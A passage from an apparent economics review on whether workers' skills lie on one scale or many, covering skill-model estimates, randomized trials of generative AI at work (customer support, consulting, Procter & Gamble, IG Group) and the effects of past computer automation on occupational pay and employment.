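and a worker who meets the requirement has no penalty. Being one point short on O*NET's seven-point scale therefore lowers productivity by 4.3 percent. The shortfall is squared, so two points cost 16 percent and three points cost 33 percent. Small gaps barely matter, which means that a displaced worker could move into a slightly harder job at little cost but not into a much harder one.

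Workers learn some kinds of skill faster than others, so some skill gaps last longer. Lise and Postel-Vinay estimate that a worker whose job demands more skill than they have closes half the gap in about seven and a half years for cognitive skill, and in less than two for manual skill. They find that interpersonal skill hardly changes over a working life. Baniya, using data on how much learning varies within the same occupation, finds instead that interpersonal skill does adjust, though slowly.

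The studies' estimates differ more sharply on how fast unused skills decay. In Lise and Postel-Vinay's draft, unused manual skill halves in about two years and unused cognitive skill in about 17. Althoff and Reichardt estimate a single decay rate for all five skills of 0.03 percent a year, which is practically zero. Both studies use the NLSY79, so the difference must come from the models or from how they select and measure workers. The decay rate matters to someone like Ana because it affects whether she could still draft after software had done the drafting for ten years.

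The published article by Lise and Postel-Vinay (2020) compares the full model with a single-skill version. Peeples reports that the single-skill version gives too little weight to career shocks, such as job loss or a lucky offer, and too much to unobserved differences in ability when explaining why some people produce more than others over a lifetime. A plausible reason is that a person stuck in the wrong kind of job looks less able on a single scale.

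### Inferring skills from careers

Tests cover only a few skills, and none of them measures how well someone handles clients. Freund and Mann instead infer 38 skills from the jobs people take and what they earn. They illustrate the method with software engineers, who write code, and economists, who write both code and prose.

Suppose engineers only code and economists split their time equally between coding and writing. A woman's log pay, leaving out pay differences that affect everyone in an occupation, is 0.8 as an engineer and 0.5 as an economist. Her coding skill is then 0.8. Her log pay as an economist is the average of her two skills, so her writing skill must be 0.2.

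If a worker has only ever been an economist, her pay shows that her coding and writing skills add up to 1, but not how much of each she has. She would have earned more as an engineer if her coding skill were above 0.5, so her choice of economics means her coding skill is probably below 0.5 and her writing skill above 0.5. This is uncertain because personal preferences and temporary shocks also affect which job people take.

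Freund and Mann apply this reasoning to about 110,000 yearly observations of 6,033 workers in the NLSY79. They estimate the average and spread of each of 38 skills and the 703 pairwise correlations between them. When they apply the method to artificial careers generated from the estimated model, they recover roughly the values they put in. This shows that the method works if the model is right, but it doesn't test whether the model is right. Freund and Mann acknowledge that any single correlation is hard to check directly.

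One known bias favours the many-skill view. Freund and Mann's model has no cost of changing occupation, so the only explanation it allows for someone staying in an occupation for years is that the job suits them unusually well. They say this probably makes skills look somewhat more specialised than they are. The effect may not be small, because workers in the 2025 version of the model stay in the same occupation from one year to the next 18 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent in the data. Althoff and Reichardt include a switching cost and estimate that changing occupation is as bad for a worker as losing 29 percent of a year's pay.

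People who change occupation tend to move to one with similar tasks, which is some independent evidence that workers have more than one kind of skill. Gathmann and Schönberg found this pattern in German records in 2010, and Freund and Mann find it in the NLSY79. Freund and Mann argue that a model with one skill cannot explain it. That seems too strong, since jobs at a similar level of complexity may also involve similar tasks, and workers who differ only in their level of skill would move between those jobs. In *The Worker-Job Surplus*, Lindenlaub and Postel-Vinay (2020) show how to use employed workers' job moves to test formally whether a single index can stand for several characteristics.

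### How much one number captures

Freund and Mann group the 38 skills into broader categories to compare their results with earlier research. The table shows the correlations between three of these categories, taken from their 2026 slides, next to the range in earlier studies.

| Pair of skills | Freund and Mann | Earlier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical and social | 0.10 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| Analytical and manual | −0.15 | −0.4 to 0.1 |
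| Social and manual | −0.34 | −0.6 to −0.4 |

The first two estimates are within the earlier ranges, and the third is just outside. On these figures, analytical skill barely predicts how well someone gets on with people.

These correlations determine the largest share of the variation in the three skills that a single number could capture. That share would be a third if the skills were unrelated and 100 percent if they always rose and fell together. It is 47 percent with Freund and Mann's correlations and 71 percent with the strongest correlations in the earlier ranges (0.7, −0.4 and −0.6), though these may not all come from the same study.

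In both cases, the best single number places people who are strong in manual work at one end and those who are strong in social and analytical work at the other, rather than ranking people from worse to better. Acemoglu and Loebbing describe this kind of index in their example with an abstract and a manual skill. It differs from a ranking of workers by pay.

The negative correlations for manual skill are somewhat suspect because they depend on how researchers construct the measure. For instance, Lise and Postel-Vinay's index of manual skill includes the average manual requirement of jobs that need the person's level of education. Jobs for graduates usually involve little manual work, so graduates get a lower manual score regardless of their actual manual ability.

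Ignoring a skill also makes a forecast less accurate when people differ widely in that skill. Freund and Mann find that people differ most in analysing and optimising systems and in producing technical documents, and much less in detailed manual tasks, preparing meals and physical labour. A single scale may therefore have been a better approximation when machines mainly replaced manual work than it is for software that writes documents.

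### Evidence for a single scale

The general factor in mental tests is the most direct evidence for a single scale. A single ranking would describe workers better if researchers looked only at office work and left out manual skill. Earlier studies found correlations between analytical and social skill as high as 0.7, at which one number accounts for 85 percent of the variation in the two. Freund and Mann's correlation is 0.10, at which one number accounts for 55 percent, barely more than the 50 percent it would account for if the two skills were unrelated.

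Both of these skills also rise with pay, while manual skill does not. This is true in Freund and Mann's estimates and in the data they compare them with. Pay is therefore a rough but usable measure of a worker's rank in office work.

In Althoff and Reichardt's model, workers have five skills but still differ strongly in overall productivity. Each skill raises productivity at every task, even tasks that hardly require it. Only the penalty for having less of a skill than a task requires makes some workers relatively better at some tasks than others. Someone with 10 percent more of all five skills is 24 percent more productive at every task, before counting any gain from smaller penalties. The broad benefit of each skill is partly an assumption, because the formula does not allow a skill to be useful in one task and useless in another.

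Althoff and Reichardt also estimate a price for each occupation, which is what the market pays for its output after allowing for the skills of its workers. Skill requirements explain about 73 percent of the variation in these prices. Demanding work pays better, as it would on a single skill scale. But the figure covers only differences between occupations, which account for 28.5 percent of the variation in log pay in the NLSY79, according to Freund and Mann. The rest is between people in the same occupation. The 73 percent also comes from all the skill requirements together, so it does not show that one overall level of difficulty would predict prices equally well.

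Another argument for a common scale is that skills may be nested, with specialised skills building on general ones. Hosseinioun and co-authors argued this in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They infer which skills depend on which from asymmetries in what occupations require. For example, nearly every job that involves drafting contracts also requires good reading, but many jobs that require good reading don't involve drafting contracts, which suggests that contract drafting builds on reading. They find that skills that closely fit the nested pattern are associated with higher pay and take longer to acquire.

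If skills are nested, specialized skills build on general ones, and a more skilled worker can do most of what a less skilled worker in the same field can. But workers specialize in different fields. A surgeon and a judge both read and reason well, and neither can do the other's job. One number could describe how advanced each worker's skills are, but predicting where they could work next would also require knowing their specialties. A judge who had to leave the law would keep the general skills and could build a new specialty on them.

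## Experiments: novices and experts, insiders and outsiders

Career records show how people did in jobs they chose. In an experiment, researchers choose the task and randomly assign who gets AI, so they can see how people cope with work they might never have picked. Most of these trials compare weaker and stronger workers at the same job (a vertical comparison), while a few compare specialists with people from another field (a horizontal comparison).

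### Weaker and stronger workers at the same job

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, so they could compare agents who had the assistant with agents who did not have it yet. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, set writing tasks for about 450 college-educated professionals and gave some of them ChatGPT. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, ran a trial with consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Cui and colleagues combined three trials with software developers. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, review all four studies and add their own trial, whose participants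 differ far more in education than colleagues at one firm usually do.

| Work | People | Average effect of AI | Weaker or less experienced | Stronger or more experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 5,172 | 15% more issues resolved per hour | 30 to 34% | Little gain in speed, slight loss of quality |
| Professional writing | About 450 | Quality up 0.45 SD, time down 40% | Larger gain | Smaller gain |
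| Consulting | 758 | 12% more tasks, each done 25% faster | Quality up 43% | Quality up 17% |
| Software development | 4,867 | 26% more tasks completed | Larger gain | Smaller gain |
| Business problem | 1,174 | Higher scores in both groups | 1.24 SD | 0.83 SD |

(SD stands for standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. On a bell curve, someone one SD above the average does better than 84 percent of people.)

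The knowledge hierarchy predicts this pattern for an AI that can only assist. The consulting figures cover only tasks that suited the AI of the time. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing from AI.

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review of trials, reports that the same customer support agent gained more from AI on relatively rare problems, which agents have had less practice solving. An experienced agent can therefore be a novice at part of the job. This is consistent with a single skill scale if the rare problems are also harder.

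Cruces and colleagues ran their trial online in Argentina between September and November 2025, with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Participants aged 25 to 45 received an email from a fictional boss, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. The task needed no specialist knowledge. The researchers compared people who had completed more than half of a degree or other course after high school with those who had completed less than half or none.

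Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 SD higher. AI raised its scores by 0.834 SD and the less educated group's by 1.242 SD. This left a gap of 0.139 SD, a quarter of the original. Scores in both groups remained spread out, so the gap did not narrow simply because everyone reached the maximum.

Everyone then answered more questions without AI, including one about the root cause of the business problem. Less educated participants who had used AI did 0.171 SD better than those who had not, so they had done more than copy its answers. But they were 0.2 SD behind the more educated participants who had used it. Participants who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the main task however little effort they made, whereas on the later questions only those who had also worked hard did much better. (People decided for themselves how hard to work, so this last comparison may partly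 reflect who they were.)

### Where the stronger gained more

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran a trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, some of whom received business advice from an assistant based on GPT-4. The average effect on revenue and profit was not statistically significant, but entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well gained just over 15 percent, while those whose businesses had been doing badly lost about 8 percent.

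The two groups asked the assistant similar questions and received similar advice. Otis and colleagues attribute the difference in results to which advice the entrepreneurs followed and how they carried it out. A support agent can send a customer the AI's suggested reply, but a shopkeeper told to advertise must still decide whether that is good advice and then advertise effectively.

Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, list ten trials and natural experiments that compare stronger and weaker workers. AI narrowed the gap in seven and widened it in three: the Kenyan trial, one with investment analysts and one with university debaters. In the wider literature, results for software developers also conflict. Daniotti and colleagues (2026) studied records of more than 160,000 people and found gains concentrated among experienced developers, the opposite of what Cui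 and colleagues found. Those records are not from a trial, so the difference may come from who used AI and for what.

In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced maintainers of open-source software took 19 percent longer to resolve issues in their own code with AI, although they believed it had sped them up. METR chose people who knew their code thoroughly and had probably already found efficient ways to work on it, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how AI affects other developers, or of how newer tools would perform.

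### Why the same tool can narrow or widen a gap

Benzell and Myers show that these results need not conflict. In their model, each job combines two tasks, and a worker's output is

$$Y = \sqrt{L_1 \times L_2}$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the worker's skills at the two tasks. If a machine can do the first task at level $A$, workers use it only if it is better at that task than they are, so $L_1$ becomes the larger of $L_1$ and $A$.

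Two hypothetical law firms each have a stronger lawyer, who produces 6, and a weaker one, who produces 2. At the first firm, the stronger lawyer is better both at drafting (a skill of 4 against 1) and with clients (9 against 4). At the second, the stronger lawyer is better with clients (36 against 1) but worse at drafting (1 against 4). Both firms then buy the same drafting software.

| Software's level at drafting | First firm: stronger, weaker | Gap | Second firm: stronger, weaker | Gap |
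|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 6, 2 | 4 | 6, 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 6, 4 | 2 | 12, 2 | 10 |
| 16 | 12, 8 | 4 | 24, 4 | 20 |

At the first firm, software at level 4 narrows the gap between the two lawyers, because it helps only the weaker one. The stronger one already drafts that well. Once the software drafts better than both of them, their output depends on their skill with clients, and the gap grows again. At the second firm, the stronger lawyer is the worse drafter, so she gains first and the gap widens from the start.

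Whether the gap at the first firm later widens depends on how one measures it. Benzell and Myers use the difference in output, which falls from 4 to 2 and then returns to 4. The ratio of the two lawyers' outputs falls from 3 to 1.5 and stays there, however good the software becomes. A forecaster who cares about relative pay would therefore conclude that the software has made the first firm permanently more equal.

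Researchers running a trial can also miss a change in which worker produces more. Suppose the second firm instead buys level-25 software for client work. The weaker lawyer now produces 10 and the stronger one still produces 6. The gap is 4, as before, but the two have switched places. Researchers would notice this only if they tracked each person's output, not just the spread before and after.

The model predicts that the gap between workers will narrow if people who are good at one skill tend to be good at others, and if the machine is better than the weakest workers but not the strongest. Benzell and Myers suggest that this describes most trials so far. In American data, scores on the mathematical and verbal parts of the SAT, a college entrance test, have a correlation of 0.61. The correlation is lower in some industries, such as legal services and the information sector (0.3 to 0.5), but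 not negative in any. Both scores measure academic skills, however, and Freund and Mann estimate that analytical and social skills are almost unrelated. The second firm may therefore be a better guide to jobs that involve both documents and clients.

Hiring can also make skills negatively correlated within a firm even when they are positively correlated among workers in general. If a firm hires only people who are equally productive overall, anyone who is better at drafting must be worse at something else. Benzell and Myers show that in the extreme case, where firms sort workers perfectly by productivity, the correlation within each firm is always negative. Real firms sort less strictly, but they tend to employ pairs like Ana and Ben.

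Most of the trials that found AI narrowing the gap between weaker and stronger workers used AI from 2024 or earlier. Once AI drafts better than the best lawyer in the firm, the model no longer predicts that the weaker lawyers will catch up. The trial results are therefore a poor basis for predicting who gains from current AI, even if they were accurate for the AI used at the time.

### When the weaker worker is a specialist

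A trial can seem to show a vertical difference between workers when the difference is horizontal. In the first table of lawyers, Ana answered four client queries an hour and Ben answered six, but Ana drafted six pages and Ben drafted four, so neither is the weaker lawyer overall. Suppose a researcher tests them only on client queries, with an AI that lets both answer seven. Ana gains 75 percent and Ben gains 17 percent, so the researcher concludes that AI helps weaker workers most. If the researcher had tested drafting instead, Ben would have been the weaker worker and gained more.

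This may have happened in medicine. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, AI scribes, which write up a doctor's notes, save time mainly for doctors who were slow at documentation. A doctor who is slow at documentation may be excellent at diagnosis. Benzell and Myers therefore urge experimenters to measure how participants' skills at different tasks are related and how the AI compares with them at each task.

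### Research and commercial staff at Procter & Gamble

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) directly compared specialists in research and development with specialists in commercial roles. Between May and July 2024, they had 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble develop ideas for their own business units, with or without an assistant built on GPT-4. Participants worked alone or in pairs with one specialist of each kind. Expert graders scored each proposal's quality and rated how technical it was, without knowing who had written it or how.

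Without AI, research staff working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff market-oriented ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. Technical proposals scored no better or worse than others on quality, which suggests that the two groups were good at different things and neither was better overall.

In many submissions, the same AI assistant had written more than three quarters of the sentences, so the proposals could be similar even if the people submitting them knew different things. The trial therefore supports the idea in Cunningham's model that a chatbot can supply what another specialist knows, but it does not show that the researchers learned anything about marketing.

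| Working arrangement | Quality compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.24 SD |
| One person with AI | +0.37 SD |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 SD |

One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that about 60 percent of a lone worker's gain came from AI doing what a colleague would have done. They call the estimate indicative, and it is very rough because it relies on a 0.15 SD difference between pairs with and without AI that could easily be due to chance. Because every pair combined people from different fields, the trial also cannot separate the benefit of a second specialty from that of a second person.

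The same trial offers a weaker test of insiders against outsiders. Some participants regularly developed new products, and others rarely did. Dell'Acqua and colleagues say that AI let the less practised staff match teams with a practised member. But among people working alone without AI, the two groups scored almost the same (0.01 SD above and 0.01 SD below the overall average), so there was hardly any gap for AI to close. AI added 0.43 SD for the practised staff and 0.32 SD for the others, and that difference too could be chance.

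### The GenAI wall

At IG Group, a British financial technology firm, the insiders started well ahead of the outsiders. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) had employees plan and then write articles like those on IG's website. The insiders were web analysts who write such articles regularly. Marketing specialists were "adjacent outsiders", and software developers and data scientists were "distant outsiders". The researchers gave AI to randomly chosen people in each group.

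The table combines average grades out of five from *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) with group sizes from *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026).

| Group | People | Planning without AI | Planning with AI | Writing with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 12 | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 26 | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
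| Developers and data scientists | 40 | 3.02 | 4.05 | About 3.4 |

In planning, AI closed a gap of about 0.8 points for both groups of outsiders. In writing, the marketing specialists with AI scored close to the web analysts with AI, but the developers and data scientists scored about 3.4 with or without it. Averaged across all groups, AI cut planning time from 63 minutes to 23 and writing time from 87 minutes to 22.

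Vendraminelli and colleagues call the point at which AI stops closing the gap the "GenAI wall". They attribute it to the distance between what a worker knows and what the task requires, which matters more for carrying out work than for planning it. In interviews, participants said that planning mainly meant recognising a good topic. Writing meant deciding which of the AI's sentences to keep, and many of the developers and data scientists simply pasted them in. Edward McFowland, one of the researchers, adds that technical staff are used to structured work, and planning an article is more structured than writing one.

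Only twelve web analysts represent the insiders, and they were split between those with AI and those without. The 0.04-point difference between them and the marketing specialists therefore means little, but the gap of about half a point between them and the larger technical group is harder to dismiss.

The trial also tested the groups only on the web analysts' work. To show that the difference is horizontal, the researchers would need to have the analysts write software as well. The grades alone don't rule out that the data scientists are lower on a single scale, though that would be an odd way to rank them.

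If the finding holds more widely, it limits which new jobs AI opens to displaced workers. In Freund and Mann's model, automating a task removes the skill barrier for everyone who was bad at it. At IG, people still had to finish the AI's work, so the barrier fell only for those who already knew roughly what a good article looked like. Mona, the mediator who moved into law, resembles the marketing specialists, because she knows what clients need from a contract and can tell whether a draft provides it. A data scientist would find the same move harder.

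The wall should disappear for any task that AI can do without a person improving its work. The IG trial took place in 2024, and a newer AI might write articles that need no editing. The developers would then do as well as the web analysts, but IG would no longer need either group to write the articles.

### The skill of judging AI's work

In Kenya and at IG, the people who gained least had trouble telling good AI output from bad. At Procter & Gamble, participants produced five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37 percent of the time. The AI users still ended up with better ideas on average because their original five were better.

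Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, find that this kind of judgement may be a separate skill. They had people comparable to early-career office workers teach themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. AI raised average performance. Participants' ability to get useful answers from the model, filter them and check them predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People with little of this ability gained hardly anything, and some did worse with AI.

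If grades and prior knowledge measured a person's place on a single skill scale, they should have predicted how much AI helped. A ranking made before AI arrived would miss skill at using AI. However, Anand and Idan also found that giving participants maps of the main concepts reduced the differences in performance, so employers may be able to partly make up for a lack of that skill.

The findings of the two studies differ on where good judgement comes from. At IG it seemed to depend on knowing the field, whereas Anand and Idan found that prior knowledge did not matter, possibly because their participants were all studying a new subject and few may have known enough for prior knowledge to make a difference.

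### Trials with AI agents

The trials described so far mostly tested tools that suggest text or answer questions. AI agents carry out longer pieces of work themselves, so workers hand over whole tasks and may rely on different skills. According to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), earlier productivity research covers only the first generation of tools. The paper uses the label that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, leaves on code it helped write, and follows developers for 28 months to record which programming languages they work in. This is a horizontal measure, because an agent could let a developer work in an unfamiliar language without making them any faster in a familiar one. But developers chose whether to use the agent, so the study is not a trial.

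In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025, updated October 2026), Ju and Aral randomly assigned 2,234 people to work on advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. The researchers had people rate the 11,024 advertisements the teams made, and also tested them on the social network X. Teams of a person and an agent produced 50 percent more advertisements per worker than teams of two people, and wrote better text. This main result compares kinds of team, so a forecaster cannot learn from it whether strong or weak copywriters gained more from the agent.

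Researchers at Harvard Business School registered another trial, *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, for February 2026. It compares ways to design and govern agents at a large company, including agents built with local knowledge. An agent with that knowledge, which insiders already have, could help a newcomer more than a general agent could.

### What a trial holds fixed

Employers have already screened the participants in workplace trials, which narrows the range of skill in the sample. Cruces and colleagues recruited participants outside firms for this reason. Workers may also leave during a long rollout. If the least productive leave, average performance rises even if nobody has learned anything. Bloom and Moore (2026), in *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, have registered a study that aims to separate learning from the effect of workers leaving.

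Researchers also decide which task everyone does. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, points out that juniors and seniors in the same profession usually do different work: a first-year lawyer drafts memos, while a partner looks after clients. If both draft a memo in a trial, the junior may gain more from AI. But at the firm, AI may take over the memos, which would take work away from the junior and not from the partner. A trial that gives each worker an AI assistant doesn't test what happens when an employer gives the task to AI and hires nobody.

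Pay also doesn't change during a trial. If AI doubles only Cleo's drafting speed, she can ask for a raise, but if it doubles the speed of every slow drafter in the country, drafting becomes cheaper and clients get part of the gain. Lichtinger adds that AI can lower pay by letting more people into an occupation, even when it makes existing workers more productive. With AI, IG's web analysts scored 0.3 points higher at planning, but the 26 marketing specialists could also use it to plan an article just as well and write one almost as well. If IG let the specialists do this work, the analysts would have twice as many competitors as colleagues.

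## Past automation: which tasks were removed and what happened to pay

Computers began taking over office and factory tasks more than forty years ago, so their effects on pay and employment have had time to appear, unlike those of the AI tools in the trials.

### When the middle shrank

The simplest forecast from a single skill scale is that technology shifts demand steadily toward workers higher on the scale. This matched what happened in the United States in the 1980s. Occupations in the lower half of the ranking by average 1980 pay lost employment share over the decade, while those in the upper half gained it. Pay rose more, or fell less, the higher a worker was on the scale.

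In the 1990s, the best-paid occupations still grew fastest, but the worst-paid also grew slightly, while those in between shrank. Economists call this pattern job polarization. Between 1999 and 2007, most of the gain in employment share went to the lowest-paid 30 percent of jobs. Sales, office, production and manual operating jobs fell from 57.3 percent of American employment in 1979 to 45.7 percent in 2009. Middle-paid jobs also fell as a share of employment in all 16 European countries in a comparison covering 1993 to 2006.

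Steadily rising demand for skill cannot explain growth at the bottom. According to the Economic Policy Institute, it also fails to explain why the pay gap between low and middle earners stopped widening and why the college wage premium grew more slowly from the early 1990s.

David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed an explanation in 2003, in what Acemoglu and colleagues call the first systematic use of a task model to study inequality. Computers of that period could do only tasks that a programmer could write down as rules. Such tasks are called routine. Adding up a column of figures is routine in this sense, but washing dishes is not, however dull it may be. As computing became cheaper, firms automated routine tasks, which were most common in middle-wage work such as bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive production. Managers at the top of the pay scale and cleaners at the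 bottom mostly did work that nobody could reduce to rules.

A single-scale model can account for polarization if machines take over tasks in the middle of the skill scale. Acemoglu and Autor assume this in their three-group model, and Acemoglu and Loebbing give a reason it might happen. Polarization is therefore evidence against steadily rising demand for skill, but not against the use of a single skill scale.

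Polarization did not last either. Deming, Ong and Summers (2025), in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, find that low-paid and middle-paid jobs have both declined while highly paid ones have grown. According to a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Changing US Labor Market* (2024), polarization was strong from 2000 to 2010, weaker until 2016, and then stopped.

Pay in routine occupations was harder to explain because it fell in some and rose in others. If machines were replacing people in these occupations, pay should have fallen.

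### Two kinds of clerk

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) illustrates the puzzle with two occupations that involved a lot of routine work in 1980. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements. Inventory clerks checked stock, compiled inventories and worked out prices.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
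| Workers, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Change in employment | −32% | +175% |
| Real hourly pay, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Real hourly pay, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |
| Change in pay | +39% | −13% |

Real pay across all occupations rose by roughly a quarter over the same period, so accounting clerks did somewhat better than average and inventory clerks much worse. A forecaster who looked only at exposure to computers would have expected similar pay changes for both. Ranking workers by pay would not have predicted the difference either, because the two occupations had similar pay in 1980, with inventory clerks earning slightly more.

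The difference was in the work that remained. *Beyond Job Displacement*, a later essay by Autor and Thompson, explains that accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, which left clerks with complex reconciliation and problem-solving. Inventory systems and handheld scanners took over tracking and pricing, which had required training, and left people to count and stock goods.

The same task can be expert work in one occupation and a side task in another. Proofreading is a chore for a professor but a central skill for an editorial assistant. Software that proofreads gives the professor more time for harder work, and it lets more people do the assistant's job.

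### Why pay and employment can move in opposite directions

In Autor and Thompson's model, each worker $i$ has one level of expertise, $e_i$, and can do a task of level $t$ only if

$$e_i \geq t$$

The knowledge hierarchy of Ide and Talamàs has the same condition for solving a problem. Autor and Thompson add that each worker in an occupation must do every task that machines don't do, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter. Everyone who qualifies is equally productive.

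Suppose people's expertise is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a job consists of stocking shelves (level 0) and setting prices (level 60). Only 40 percent of people can do it. If software sets the prices, everyone can do it. The larger supply of qualified workers pushes pay down, and firms hire more of them at the lower pay. Automation also has the more familiar effect of leaving less work for people to do, which reduces demand for workers and lowers both pay and employment.

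In the opposite case, software takes over an easy task, such as one at level 20 in a job whose hardest task is at level 60. The same 40 percent of people still qualify for the job. In the model, their pay rises because they are more productive. Employment in their occupation stays the same, falling only relative to occupations that have just opened up to everyone. The model alone therefore doesn't explain why a third of accounting clerks' jobs disappeared.

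Autor and Thompson say that higher requirements reduce the number of qualified people. If only easy tasks disappear, this requires employers to become more demanding about the hard ones. An employer might accept a clerk who struggles with difficult accounts if these take an hour a day, but not if they take all day. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge a simpler possibility: clerks became so productive that fewer of them could do all the bookkeeping anyone wanted. Their model excludes this by assuming that customers spend more in total on an occupation's output when it becomes cheaper.

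The order in which machines take over tasks also affects pay. In the model, an occupation's pay rises while machines take over its easier tasks and drops suddenly when they take over the hardest. Warehouse jobs may be following the opposite pattern. According to the essay, Amazon's inventory systems first removed much of the thinking from the work. Robots may now remove the physical part, which would leave fewer, more technical and better-paid jobs.

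*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that licensing rules may still keep newcomers out of an occupation even if machines can do its hardest task.

### Measuring expertise from words

To test these ideas, Autor and Thompson needed to measure how much expertise each task requires without using pay, because they wanted to explain pay. They used the vocabulary of official task descriptions. Specialists invent short words for ideas they use often, such as "elasticity" in economics, and most other people rarely encounter them.

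The measure starts from an index of about 140,000 English words, compiled from educational texts:

$$\text{index} = 10 \times (\log_{10} U + 4)$$

where $U$ is how often a word occurs, adjusted for how widely it is spread across subjects. A word that scores ten points lower is ten times rarer on this measure. "Color" scores 61 and "luminance" 30.5. The adjustment for subjects separates technical words from words that are merely unusual. "Pernicious" is rare, but it turns up in writing on law, medicine and literature alike, so it is a poor sign of expertise.

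Autor and Thompson reverse the index so that rarer words count as more expert. They average it over the words in each task, then over the tasks in each occupation. They also correct it with a list of words that most ten-year-olds know, because words like "mop" are rare in print but not technical.

The measure produces some odd errors. Putting an inspection sticker on a car scores 2.4 SD above the average occupation, while managing in-house communication courses scores 3.9 SD below it. A physicist's task of devising tests for materials also scores low, because its description uses only common words. Still, occupations with higher scores pay more. Occupations one SD higher in expertise paid 0.16 log points more in 1980 and 0.31 more in 2018. Among occupations in the same broad field whose workers have similar education, the figures are 0.07 and 0.12.

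Autor and Thompson identified which tasks disappeared by comparing the US government's 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with the 2018 edition of O*NET. Because the wording differs almost everywhere, they used a language model to represent each task description as a point in space, with similar meanings close together. They counted 1977 tasks with no 2018 task nearby as removed, and 2018 tasks with no 1977 task nearby as added. For file clerks, punching data onto cards disappeared and entering data into computers appeared.

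A removed task may have been automated, but firms may also have moved it abroad, or the newer catalogue may simply omit it. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) uses a stricter category, which includes a missing task only if automation, obsolescence or a similar decline in human work could plausibly explain its absence.

### What happened to pay and employment

Autor and Thompson matched these changes to pay and employment between 1980 and 2018 in 303 occupations covering all civilian employment. The table shows how changes over a decade are related among occupations in the same broad field. Each row holds the other kind of change constant.

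| Change in an occupation | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 SD | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

Removing inexpert tasks raises an occupation's average expertise, and removing expert tasks lowers it. When removals lower the average by 0.1 standard deviations, pay falls by about 1.5 percent and employment rises by about 7 percent, though the employment estimate excludes four occupations that nearly vanished. Adding expert tasks is also associated with higher pay, but the estimate of its effect on employment is too imprecise to support a conclusion.

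These relationships are clear on average but would be a poor guide to any one occupation. Changes in expertise alone account for only 3.5 percent of the variation between occupations in pay growth and 2.3 percent of the variation in employment growth. Changes in the number of tasks account for 8 percent of the variation in pay growth and 13 percent in employment growth. Errors in the vocabulary measure probably hide some of the effect of expertise.

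When Acemoglu and colleagues compare groups of people instead of occupations, they find a pattern closer to a fall in demand. Among their 500 groups of American workers, losing 10 percent of tasks to automation between 1980 and 2016 was associated with a 12 percent fall in relative pay and an 8.2 percent fall in hours worked per person. This is consistent with the results for occupations. If people from another group take jobs as inventory clerks, employment in that occupation rises without adding hours for the group that used to do the work. More recent evidence from job advertisements conflicts directly with the employment result for occupations. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) finds that only automation that lowers expertise predicts job loss.

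Correlations between changing tasks and changing pay don't show which caused which. Autor and Thompson therefore ran a second test that uses only data describing each occupation in 1977. They had a language model sort tasks into routine, abstract and manual. Routine tasks made up half of all tasks in 1977 and two thirds of the tasks later removed, but only a sixth of the tasks added. They then calculated how much each occupation's average expertise would change if all its routine tasks disappeared.

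Pay rose by about 5 percent for each SD of predicted gain in expertise and fell in jobs with a predicted loss. This is stronger evidence, because pay growth after 1980 cannot have changed a job's tasks in 1977. But one SD of predicted gain raised measured expertise by only 0.04 SD. If pay responded only to that change, one SD of measured expertise would raise pay by about 1.4 log points, roughly eight times the direct estimate of 0.175. Either the vocabulary measure misses most of the real change in expertise, or the loss of routine tasks also affected pay in other ways.

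The employment result is weaker in this test. The estimated effect is close to zero in the full sample and becomes a clear fall of about 15 percent per SD only without the four occupations that nearly vanished (telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators and lathe operators). In the model, every occupation keeps some simple tasks that machines cannot do, so losing its expert tasks opens it to more people. But telephone operators had little left to do once machines connected the calls. A forecaster needs to know that people will still do an occupation's simple tasks before predicting that it will grow as it becomes easier to enter.

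### A scale within each occupation

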